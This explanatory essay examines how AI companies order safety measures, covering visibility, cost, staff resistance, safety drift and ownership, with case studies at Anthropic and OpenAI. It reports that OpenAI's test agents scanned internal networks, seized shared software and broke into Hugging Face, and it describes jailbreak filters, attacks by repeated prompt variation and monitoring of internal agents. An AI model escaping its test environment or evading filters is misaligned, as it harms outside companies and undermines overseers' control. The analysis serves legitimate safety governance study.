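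The survey asked companies how far they had implemented their frameworks, which gives a rough test of decoupling. Google DeepMind reported full implementation, Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. Z.ai has no published framework. The form asked companies that chose "substantially implemented" to list what was missing and when it would be ready, but Anthropic's and Meta's printed answers include neither. So at least three of the four frameworks were not fully implemented. Still, a company that admits this isn't keeping up the pretense that Meyer and Rowan describe, and some lag is normal when companies keep revising their frameworks.

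### Safeguards inside the company

Internal deployment, a developer's own use of its models, is a better place to look for an effect of visibility. Employees often use a model to write code and run experiments before the public gets it, and outsiders see almost nothing of this.

*"We can't trust them completely"* (Gioino, October 2026) reported a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers at the think tank GovAI. At a briefing in Washington on September 29, Chan told reporters that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan gave no figures or specific cases. The warning about current practice came from the briefing, not from the paper the two had published the day before with coauthors from OpenAI and Anthropic. That paper is about a future risk, that AI could speed up its own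 development.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during tests run without the usual safeguards. The missing safeguards don't by themselves show neglect, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks while a filter stops it from hacking. But they can leave monitoring on during these tests. Anthropic has conceded that its work on monitoring internal agents "missed" evaluations, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

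Anthropic's alignment audits, which look for signs that a model might cause harm on its own, can come later for internal models than for public ones. Under a roadmap goal from February 2026, Anthropic would finish the audit before publicly releasing any significantly more capable model. For an internal model that could pose notable new risks, it would do the audit "within a reasonable period of time" after deployment. Under the rules, the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before the audit is complete, as long as the company later finishes it and seeks a second approval.

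At Anthropic, the same audit comes before public deployment but often after deployment to employees. Anthropic retired the whole goal on October 19, 2026, to reconsider which goals are most useful for alignment, so the clause is no longer in its roadmap. It is unclear from the roadmap whether the practice has changed.

Other developers also seem to test later for internal use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had completed their safety tests only after broad internal deployment, when many teams were already using the model for normal work. Z.ai said its requirements are less strict for internal use than for release.

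The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a long gap in the use of Anthropic's filter against biological weapons, drawing on a risk report that the company published in August. Anthropic introduced the filter in May 2025, but until April 2026 it didn't run on the platforms where contractors test the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the gap in the usual records.

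Anthropic later had a model search all the contractors' messages, and staff read some of the exchanges it flagged. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and the company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk.

Anthropic protected its public product a year before its contractor platforms because it hadn't thought of the platforms as a source of risk. Nobody seems to have chosen that order, but visibility may help explain why the platforms went unprotected for so long. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways past the filter on the public product, and one of them would probably have noticed fairly soon if the filter had been off. Visibility can affect whether a measure keeps working, as well as when a company first adopts it.

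Some companies have also built internal safeguards without much outside pressure. OpenAI monitors all its standard internal coding agents with a strong model that reads each agent's full record, including its reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. Z.ai reports that it logs all internal use and analyzes it for abnormal activity. The Future of Life Institute found no public plan for internal monitoring at xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Some of them may have a system they haven't written about, which is why hidden measures are hard to judge from outside.

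### Other explanations for the same order

Companies could put public safeguards first for reasons unrelated to credit, the best of which is probably the number of users. A public model has millions of users, most of whom the company knows nothing about, while an internal model has a few thousand, all of them employees the company has interviewed. If the danger is that someone will ask for help with a weapon, a filter on the public product prevents much more harm than one on the internal model, and a company that followed the scheduling model would build it first.

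The small number of internal users is little comfort when the danger comes from the model itself. A misbehaving agent inside a developer may have access to the company's code and computing clusters, and its model may be more capable than anything on the market. Internal use is also usually when a new model first works on long tasks in the real world. For this kind of risk, it's hard to see why an alignment audit should be more urgent for the public version.

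Visible measures may also come first because they are more mature. Companies were filtering text for years before language models became popular, but until recently there were few AI agents to monitor. Anthropic writes that its internal use of agents had outgrown the usual methods of controlling access and monitoring. Maturity could explain why the company still lists comprehensive internal logs as a goal for January 2027, more than a year and a half after it introduced the filter. It can't explain the gap on the contractor platforms, since the filter already existed.

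The burden of implementing a measure doesn't explain that gap very well either. Extending a working filter to another platform probably takes little work compared with building it. Visible measures can also take a lot of work. Karnofsky's account of the public filter describes a large effort across many departments. Burden may matter more for the audits, because holding back a new model until the audit is complete would make researchers wait for a tool that speeds up their work. Letting them start early avoids that delay.

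However, some evidence suggests that less visible measures sometimes come first. In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. The effort began before the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, and customers could see the missing features but not the better security. In May, ten days before the public deadline, Anthropic also postponed the first phase of an ambitious research project on extreme security by four and a half months. It did this so that staff could work on a long list of smaller improvements, the kind of "unsexy" work that Karnofsky worried about.

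Visibility alone doesn't explain either decision well. However, the list of smaller improvements is a goal on the public roadmap, so that work is partly visible. The account of the April effort also comes only from Anthropic, which published it on August 31, when it had good reason to show that it took security seriously.

The number of users seems enough to explain why filters on public products came first. Visibility seems a more plausible explanation for why companies test models later when they are meant for internal use, and why a gap in a hidden place can last eleven months. But the evidence for this comes from a few cases, mostly at one unusually open company.

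### The case for rewarding visible measures

There's a good argument for considering visibility when choosing measures, even though it can lead to mistakes. Outsiders can hold a company accountable only for what they can see. If customers and regulators gave equal credit for hidden work, they would have to take the company's word for it, and a careless company could claim to have done as much as a careful one.

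In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it would put development or deployment on hold in certain situations. In the second, it wrote that its response "may involve" a pause, and the third has no such commitment. The Future of Life Institute could trace the change and criticize it because the company had published each version. If the promise had been an internal rule, the company could have dropped it without outsiders knowing.

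Visible safeguards also get more testing. Thousands of people try to get past a public filter, some for money and some for fun, and the company can fix the weaknesses they find. A hidden safeguard may have only its builders to test it.

Rewarding visibility can discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found and disclosed a gap in the safeguards on its contractor platforms, and the disclosure led to a headline about bioweapons. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The others may have no such gaps, or they may not have checked. A company that never looks has nothing embarrassing to disclose, so readers who compare headlines may conclude that it's safer.

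It would therefore be better to make hidden measures easier to see, for example by giving independent evaluators access inside the company, than to stop rewarding the visible ones. In the two-task model, this means rewarding the hidden task, b, as well as the visible one, a.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful data would be the dates when each measure took effect on the public product, on contractor platforms and in internal use. Comparing the same measure, such as a filter, across these settings holds its maturity and much of its cost constant. If the filter reached a heavily used but hidden platform later than a small public one, the number of users couldn't be the reason for the delay.

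Researchers would also need to know how many engineer-weeks each measure took. Hidden measures that took little work should come before visible measures that took a lot if the amount of work determines the order, but after them if visibility does. For a fair comparison, the list would have to include measures that a company considered and postponed, because measures that were never built have no launch date and would otherwise be left out.

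Changes in what outsiders grade offer another way to test whether visibility affects priorities. The *AI Safety Index* kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two, on major safety incidents and military use of AI. If companies now improve faster in these two areas than in similar areas that nobody grades, visibility is probably part of the cause. A researcher would also have to check the companies' internal practices, because a company can improve its grade by writing a better document without changing what it does.

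## How cost and internal resistance delay measures

A measure that outsiders would praise can still stall if people inside the company have to give something up for it. A filter on a public AI model, for example, slows answers and sometimes blocks a chemistry student's homework question, and staff have to handle the complaints. How strongly people resist depends on the size of the burden and how many of them share it.

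### Six kinds of cost

| Cost | Example | Who bears it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch delay | Holding back a model until its tests are complete | Product and sales teams, and customers waiting for the model | People whom a dangerous model could harm |
| Computing power | Running a second model to monitor every AI agent | Researchers who get fewer chips, or customers who get less service | The company, and others whom a misbehaving agent could harm |
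| Slower answers | Checking each answer before the user sees it | All users, and the engineers who answer for speed | Potential victims of misuse |
| Harmless requests blocked | Refusing a biologist's question about a toxin | Honest users in a few fields, and support staff | Potential victims of a biological attack |
| Customer privacy | Storing prompts to look for patterns of misuse | Banks, hospitals, law firms and their clients | Victims of hacking and fraud, including customers whose passwords thieves have stolen |
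| Researchers' time | Requiring approval for each use of the model's weights | Researchers who work with the weights | The company, and anyone whom a thief could harm with the model |

Most of the people who bear these costs work for the company or pay it, while many of those who benefit do neither. A bank that dislikes a privacy rule can take its business to a competitor, but the future victims of a cyberattack don't know they have any reason to complain.

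A product team can get daily complaints about the harmless requests a safety filter blocks but no feedback about the attacks it prevents. Suppose users send 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand will stop 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. About 99 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless, but the filter may still be well worth having if even one of the 95 dangerous requests would have led to an attack.

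People also argue about costs before anyone has measured them. Anthropic's research project on extreme security is an exception. The company built small prototypes of how its staff would work under such security and focused on testing how much productivity they would lose. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October it had started to put some of the necessary controls into production and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It gave no figure for the lost productivity, so it's hard to say whether the loss was smaller than people had feared or the company became more willing to accept it.

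### Costs that fall on one team or on many

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. The same argument applies to teams in a company.

Suppose that strict limits on access to a model's weights would cost 40 weeks of work, all of it from one research team. A new logging standard would also cost 40 weeks, but 20 teams would each do two. Objecting to a measure takes a team one week of memos and meetings, and has a 10 percent chance of stopping the measure. A team gains from objecting if

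p × c > k

where p is the chance of success, c is what the measure would cost the team, and k is the cost of objecting. For the research team, p × c is 0.1 × 40, or four weeks, so it objects. For each of the 20 teams it is 0.1 × 2, or a fifth of a week, so none of them bothers. The two measures have the same total cost, but only the limits on weights meet a fight.

Delays to the logging standard come later, when each of the 20 teams has to do two weeks of work that none of them considers urgent. If each team has a 95 percent chance of finishing on time, and the delays are independent, the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Nineteen finished teams may be enough for most purposes, but not if an agent misbehaves in the twentieth team's system.

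A measure that burdens a single team tends to stall before approval, while one that spreads the burden across teams can win approval easily and then stay half finished for months. Executives who judge resistance by the number of objections will probably underestimate how long a shared measure takes. Anthropic's filter was a shared measure, since it needed work from many departments.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

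Teams that build new models notice quickly when chips go to safety research instead. To protect safety research from this competition for chips, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power in 2023 to a new Superalignment team. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, was supposed to work out how to control AI much smarter than people.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Because Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders had already left that year, Fortune (2024) asked whether OpenAI was gradually depleting its safety staff. Leike wrote on social media that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and said that other research groups would take over its work. Later that month, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders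 had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that its share had never come close to 20 percent.

These accounts come from people who had left or who spoke anonymously, and OpenAI hasn't published figures that would confirm or refute them. The four-year pledge also had no public schedule and technically runs until mid-2027, so in any given quarter the company could give the chips to someone else and still intend to catch up. Catching up would also take a much smaller share of its computing power now, because the pledge covered only a fifth of what OpenAI had in 2023 and it has far more today. But Gan's argument for doing safety research early applies here too.

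### Risk reduction per unit of "business pain"

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, has a rule of thumb that companies should seek the most risk reduction they can get per unit of "business pain", though Karnofsky doesn't value business goals for their own sake. Karnofsky worries that burdensome measures with modest benefits do harm, because they take safety-minded staff away from more useful work and turn other people against safety policies in general.

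The rule resembles Smith's rule for scheduling, but uses pain instead of time. In the following example, the company carries out every measure with a ratio of at least 1.

| Measure | Estimated risk reduction | Business pain | Ratio | Ratio if the company halves its estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Logs | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Strict limits on access to weights | 9 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

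Halving the estimate doesn't change the order, but the company now drops the limits on weights, which would have reduced the risk more than either of the other measures. The main objection to the rule is that the company both estimates the risk and decides how much pain it will accept, and it makes more money if it thinks the risk is small. The estimate can come out low without anyone lying, because AI risk is so uncertain that honest people can defend very different numbers, and a manager with a deadline will find the low ones easier to believe. If managers are most skeptical about the measures that would hurt them most, the order changes too.

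Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from Karnofsky. Under Anthropic's old policy, the company could have been forced to slow down or pause if it found that a model had crossed certain levels of ability. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models hadn't crossed them and that safeguards were on track, but thinks nobody made an unreasonable decision.

Karnofsky concluded that staff can describe risks more honestly if a high estimate doesn't automatically stop the company. That seems plausible, but a high estimate may then have less effect on what the company does. An independent estimate of the risk would help with both problems. Anthropic is moving toward outside review of its risk reports, which Karnofsky describes as potentially very valuable and still quite experimental.

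A company with limited staff has to put some measures last even if it rejects the rule. It could at least publish its estimates of how much each measure reduces risk separately from its estimates of cost and internal resistance. Outsiders could then see whether it left out a measure because the measure does little or because the cost or resistance is high.

### The case of zero data retention

The objections to data retention came from customers. Some business customers have a zero data retention arrangement, under which Anthropic doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers except as needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. It does keep the results of its safety classifiers.

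Deleting prompts as soon as they have been checked protects trade secrets and patients' records, but it also makes some attacks harder to detect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one of 300 will succeed. A system can recognize that these prompts are related if it keeps them for a month, but not if it deletes each one after checking it.

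| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| February 19 | Set a goal of studying its retention policies by April 1 | Zero retention for every customer would "greatly hamper" the detection of misuse |
| March 29 | Finished the internal study | It had promised to announce a new goal, or a decision against one, within six weeks |
| May 5 | Decided not to set a dated public goal | A major project was under way, and other internal processes would keep it moving |
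| June 9 | Required 30-day retention for its most capable models | Some attacks are visible only across many requests |
| September 1 | Announced a new system, and allowed eligible customers zero retention until it was ready | Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with retention |

In May, after studying the problem, Anthropic declined to set a public deadline for fixing it. The measure doesn't seem to have lost priority or been delayed as a result, since the retention rule took effect five weeks later. Anthropic's explanation that internal processes would be enough holds up fairly well for this stage.

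The resistance came after the launch, from customers in regulated industries. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that they understood the argument for data retention but still couldn't use the models, because they would have had to notify their own clients that Anthropic was storing data, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules about sensitive material. These customers were also well placed to get Anthropic's attention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes talks with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and with every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

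Competition probably added to the pressure. The Stack notes that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, a month before Anthropic's announcement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes Anthropic as backing away from its rule after customers objected, while Anthropic presents the change as a way to combine privacy with monitoring over time.

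Both descriptions are partly right. Under the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search the data for signs of misuse, but they send any alert to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The data is still retained, but customers now bear much of the cost, because they pay their cloud provider for storage and need staff to review the alerts. They seem to prefer this. As Help Net Security points out, they had objected to who would review the data, and many already employ people cleared to read it.

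The new arrangement should work well against thieves who steal a bank's access, because the bank wants to catch them. It may be weaker if the customer misuses the model, since the alert then goes to the organization that caused it. That risk is probably small with a large bank and bigger with a little-known company, so the arrangement's effectiveness depends heavily on which customers are eligible.

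From September 1 until the new system reaches them, eligible customers can use Anthropic's most capable models without data retention. If the company was right in June that detecting some attacks requires stored data, it can't detect those attacks as well among these customers during that period, although filters still check each request. Anthropic restored these customers' privacy before the replacement was ready. It might have waited for the replacement if the burden of retention had fallen on people with less influence.

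### Gradual drift

Anthropic changed its retention rule openly, on a known date. Safety can also erode through many small, unannounced decisions, a process the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997).

Rasmussen pictures all the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The organization goes broke beyond the first, staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push activity away from bankruptcy by asking for more output at lower cost, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures tend to move the work toward the boundary of safe operation.

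People notice the cost and workload boundaries because budgets and tired colleagues give constant feedback. The safety boundary is much harder to see, especially in a system with several layers of protection, where someone can skip a check without anything going wrong. How close one team is to an accident may also depend on which checks other teams have skipped. One of Rasmussen's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbor, the timetable and the crew's duties, and none of them could see how those decisions would combine.

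A safety campaign can move work away from the boundary of safe operation, but the pressure to reduce costs and workload continues after the campaign ends. Rasmussen therefore recommended making the boundary visible and teaching people to recognize when they are near it, instead of only adding rules.

Rasmussen's model explains the pressure, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), explained how people under such pressure can come to believe that they are still being safe. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986 because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first found damage to a ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design allowed for no damage, so they analyzed the damage, concluded that the joint had a margin of safety and classified the risk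 as acceptable. When later flights came back with damaged rings, the earlier successes made the damage look normal. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, with formal reviews and paperwork at each step, while the standard they applied slowly loosened. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued that it was too cold to fly. Their own managers overruled them, partly because the engineers couldn't prove it with the kind of data NASA expected.

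At AI companies, there is more evidence for Rasmussen's pressures than for Vaughan's moving standard. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two employees warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reproduces a passage reporting the employees' claim that OpenAI added no security protocols in response. This is a fairly pure example of the economic pressure in Rasmussen's model. Anthropic's backlog of faulty training environments looks more like workload pressure.

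Months after the warnings, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later published a timeline of the signals that came before:

- Around May 26, a team noticed that agents were reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
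- On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared piece of software. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about.
- On July 7, the cybersecurity tests resumed. The next day, agents began to get out through a different weakness.

The decision to let the test continue on June 27 resembles what Vaughan found, since people saw a warning sign and classified it as tolerable. The rest of the timeline fits less well, because staff treated the July 5 discovery as a real problem. OpenAI also says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know at the time how significant the agents' communication with each other was. If so, they can't have become used to that warning sign. Their lack of information is closer to Vaughan's finding that important information got lost on its way up through NASA.

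Six weeks is also a short time for a standard to drift. To show normalization, a researcher would need dated records, like NASA's flight reviews, showing the same group judging the same behavior more and more leniently. No AI company has published such records. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals, but that would be true after a single bad decision as well as after a long drift.

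### The cost of speaking up

Employees are often the first to notice that work is getting close to the safety boundary, but warning others can have negative consequences, and most of them fall on the person who speaks. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

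OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it didn't publish the details. In a statement, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust (quoted in Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

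The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told Korbak only verbally that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which was part of the job. Wang says the company objected to her opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never removed it, though she had asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on October 8, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and warned that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak.

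Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that also worked on the review of the incident. This detail could support either side, because disappearing messages make it harder for a company to check what its staff have shared but are also a common privacy setting. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

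Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. AI companies have good reasons to control information, since a careless message about an unpatched weakness could help an attacker. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. An engineer who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak losing a job may decide to avoid all conversations with outside evaluators, including those the company wants.

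If staff stop reporting problems, executives will underestimate the risk, so costly measures will look less worthwhile and may be put off. Measures that outsiders can't see are likely to be delayed most, because no one outside the organization can supply the missing warnings.

In 2024, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of very capable AI. Fortune (2024) also reported that Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for such AI, left in October and complained of growing limits on what OpenAI's researchers could publish. A company can limit what researchers publish without punishing them for raising concerns internally, and vice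 versa.

OpenAI executives put speed ahead of better monitoring to keep releases on time, but the company still faced a delay. Constantin reports that by October 29, 2026, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. That day, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked the company to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They wanted the pause to last until independent oversight was in place. They also asked what three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns.

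## How ownership decides what gets done

An employee who reports a missing safety measure needs someone with the power to act on the report. Often no one has that power, because the work is split among several teams that each have higher priorities. A measure that one team can finish alone therefore tends to get done before one that needs several teams, even when the second would prevent more harm.

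### The wait for the last team

Suppose a safety team is considering two measures. It can write a new set of tests by itself in three weeks, and the tests would cut harm by 3 units a week. A filter in every product would cut harm by 10 units a week, but it needs one week of work from each of six other teams. If all six started at once, the filter would be ready in a week.

They won't all start at once, because each has its own deadlines. Say each team starts after a random wait that averages four weeks, independently of the others and with the same chance of starting on any given day. Since any of the six could be first, the first start comes after only 4/6 of a week on average. The second comes 4/5 of a week later, and so on, until only one team is left and the company waits another four weeks for it. The average wait until all of them have started is

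w × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

where w is the average wait for one team and n is the number of teams. For six teams that's 9.8 weeks, so the filter works after 10.8. Without the waits, its ratio of harm prevented to time is 10, against 1 for the tests. With them, the ratio drops to about 0.9, and the tests look like the better place to start.

But Smith's rule, which ranks jobs by that ratio, assumes that a job keeps the team busy for as long as it lasts, and a team that is waiting for other people can do other work. The safety team should send its six requests on the first day and write the tests while it waits. The tests will still be ready in week 3. Writing the tests first would delay the filter by three weeks and allow 30 more units of harm. So the one-team measure can finish first, as long as the team doesn't put off starting the shared one.

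One reason people put off safety work may be the way engineers divide up tasks. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, universities and open source projects. Software engineers like to build systems from modules, self-contained parts that one person can change without knowing the details of the rest. Similarly, an ethics issue got attention if the public already worried about it and someone could turn it into a module that didn't slow development, as with narrow kinds of bias and privacy problems. Other work often stayed undone or went to contractors and low-status staff, including a woman who felt stuck with "release steps", administrative work that nobody else wanted.

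This evidence predates ChatGPT, and the sample was small and almost entirely male. The interviews show that people avoided the shared work and why, but not how much later it got done.

### Responsibility, authority and resources

The owner of a safety measure needs responsibility, authority and resources. Someone has responsibility for a measure if colleagues expect that person to get it done and will ask questions if it doesn't happen. Authority is the power to make the decisions the work requires, including ones that other teams have to follow. Resources are the staff time, money and computing power to do the work.

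If nobody is responsible for a system that logs what AI agents do, every team can agree that logs would be useful without any of them starting to build it. A security engineer with responsibility and a budget but no authority can build the system, but can't make the research teams send their data to it. An engineer with authority but no staff can set a logging standard and a deadline, but can't get the software built. All three situations might appear as "in progress" in a quarterly review.

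Several of the people Widder and Nafus interviewed were missing at least one of the three. One engineer had no time set aside for responsible AI and said nobody at the top had asked for it. Another, who worked on body-scanning technology, had to fill out an ethics assessment that asked many questions about the wider product and business. Answering them felt like overstepping, so this person was responsible for the form but lacked the authority to make the claims in it. At a different company, engineers often filled out the assessments. A researcher there who talked to customers thought someone in that position might do it better, but it wasn't the researcher's role.

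Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, found similar confusion even earlier. They interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations in late 2019, and the question "Whose job is this?" came up repeatedly as a problem. Eleven of the 26 volunteered their time for responsible AI work, and whether anyone listened to them depended partly on their seniority. Volunteers take on responsibility without resources, and junior ones usually lack authority too, so the work may stop when they get busy or change jobs. Many companies have since created dedicated posts, so the figure of eleven in 26 probably doesn't reflect how common volunteering is now.

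*Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster's literature review, also lists authority, or "power to act," as one of four common barriers, along with modularity, organizational culture and the belief that technology is neutral.

A formal mandate doesn't guarantee resources. OpenAI's Superalignment team had well-known leaders and a public promise of a share of the company's computing power, but according to people familiar with the team, it never got close to that share.

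### The rollout of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers

A single safeguard can need many owners. Anthropic's filter, for example, consists of classifiers that check both prompts and answers, and the work that Anthropic planned in October 2024 and Karnofsky later described comes to roughly six jobs. The last column of the table lists possible failures, not events at Anthropic.

| Job | What it involves | What could happen if nobody owns it |
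|---|---|---|
| Production integration | Building the classifiers into live systems, so that they score an answer while the model is still writing it | One product runs without the filter |
| Running cost | Making the filter as cheap and smooth as possible while keeping it strong enough | A product team weakens it to save money |
| Updates | Retraining the classifiers on new jailbreaks and changing the production systems to match | A known jailbreak keeps working |
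| Customer complaints | Dealing with customers whose harmless requests the filter blocks | Staff loosen the filter for whoever complains most |
| Exemptions | Deciding who may work without the filter, based on their trustworthiness and purpose | A vaccine researcher can't work, or an attacker gets an exemption |
| Partner platforms | Getting other companies that offer the models to run the same classifiers and follow the same rules | Attackers move to the platform with the weakest filter |

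These jobs affect each other. If engineers retrain the classifiers to catch more jailbreaks, the filter may also block more harmless questions, which leads to more complaints and requests for exemptions. A cheaper classifier might please the product teams but miss more attacks. The people who do these jobs have different managers, so someone has to settle their conflicts.

At Anthropic, much of this fell to the Responsible Scaling Officer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company promised to create this post in the first version of its policy. The officer met regularly with the departments and took part in many decisions that could affect the filter. Karnofsky, an adviser who reported to the officer, helped answer teams' questions about what the policy's commitments required of them.

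The policy also helped because everyone in the company knew that resistance to jailbreaks was a public goal that the leadership supported. An engineer who wanted to do something that put that resistance at risk could expect objections, and possibly a conversation with someone more senior.

In the example with six teams, an officer who cut the average wait from four weeks to one would get the filter working in about three and a half weeks instead of almost eleven. But the officer would have to shorten the wait for every team. If five teams started immediately and the sixth still waited four weeks on average, the filter would take five weeks.

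Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the officer authority as well as responsibility. The officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, decides how to interpret the policy, and reviews major contracts, such as deals with companies that offer the models on their own platforms. Reviewing contracts is especially useful for the last job in the table, because Anthropic can't direct another company's engineers but can make the filter a condition of the deal. This version took effect in July 2026, well after the rollout, so the officer's powers may have been different then.

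A written report helped maintain the filter after launch. When Anthropic switched on its stronger protections in May 2025, it wanted to explain to its board and the public why it thought they met its standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that gathering the information in one place made the biggest weaknesses easier to see. Since then, when someone has proposed changing the filter or granting an exemption, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. People without the authority to stop a change can slow it down this way.

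All this comes from an insider who worked for the officer. Karnofsky credits the policy with making the filter strong, but we can't compare the result with what Anthropic would have done without such a policy. He also has doubts about whether the filter deserved its priority, which matters because the same people could have worked on something else.

The officer and the policy also had less effect on preparations for the next level of protection. Those goals seemed "daunting and abstract", and the earlier urgency was gone. A coordinator can probably help much more when people already know how to do the work.

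A coordinator also can't assign work that nobody has thought of. The six jobs cover customers and partner companies but not the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers, and the filter stayed off there until April 2026.

### What 161 studies found

Anthropic is unusual, and the August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues covers many more companies, mostly of different kinds. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers that used interviews, surveys or similar methods to study people who work on AI in industry. The 161 papers date from 2019 to August 2025 and are about responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy and explainability as well as safety.

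The sample is mostly Western. About 130 of the papers included participants from the United States, 62 from the United Kingdom or the rest of Europe, and only nine from Asia. (Elsewhere, the review gives the American share as 38 percent, without explaining the difference.) Most of the papers also deal with older kinds of AI rather than generative models. Deng and colleagues call for more research on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the speed and the stakes may create different problems. Only two papers used controlled experiments, so the review provides much better evidence of what practitioners complain about than of whether giving a measure an owner gets it finished sooner.

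The most common complaint was lack of support. More than 120 of the papers mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Managers often assign engineers to the core model first, and the remaining specialists must fit their tests into the product team's schedule and budget. As a result, some test systems only superficially. In several studies, practitioners said that colleagues avoided this work because other projects offered more resources, leaving even fewer people who could own it. However, the figure counts papers, not companies, and people who agree to an interview about responsible AI may be more frustrated than their colleagues.

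Ownership seems to have improved over time. In the earlier studies, the work often depended on individual advocates who improvised. Studies from 2023 onward describe more dedicated roles and regular procedures. However, a few studies of finance, hiring and healthcare found companies that formally required fairness tests but rarely assigned people with the skills to run them. Some newer studies also found that nobody was clearly responsible for documentation. Review boards for AI systems are still rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority or resources.

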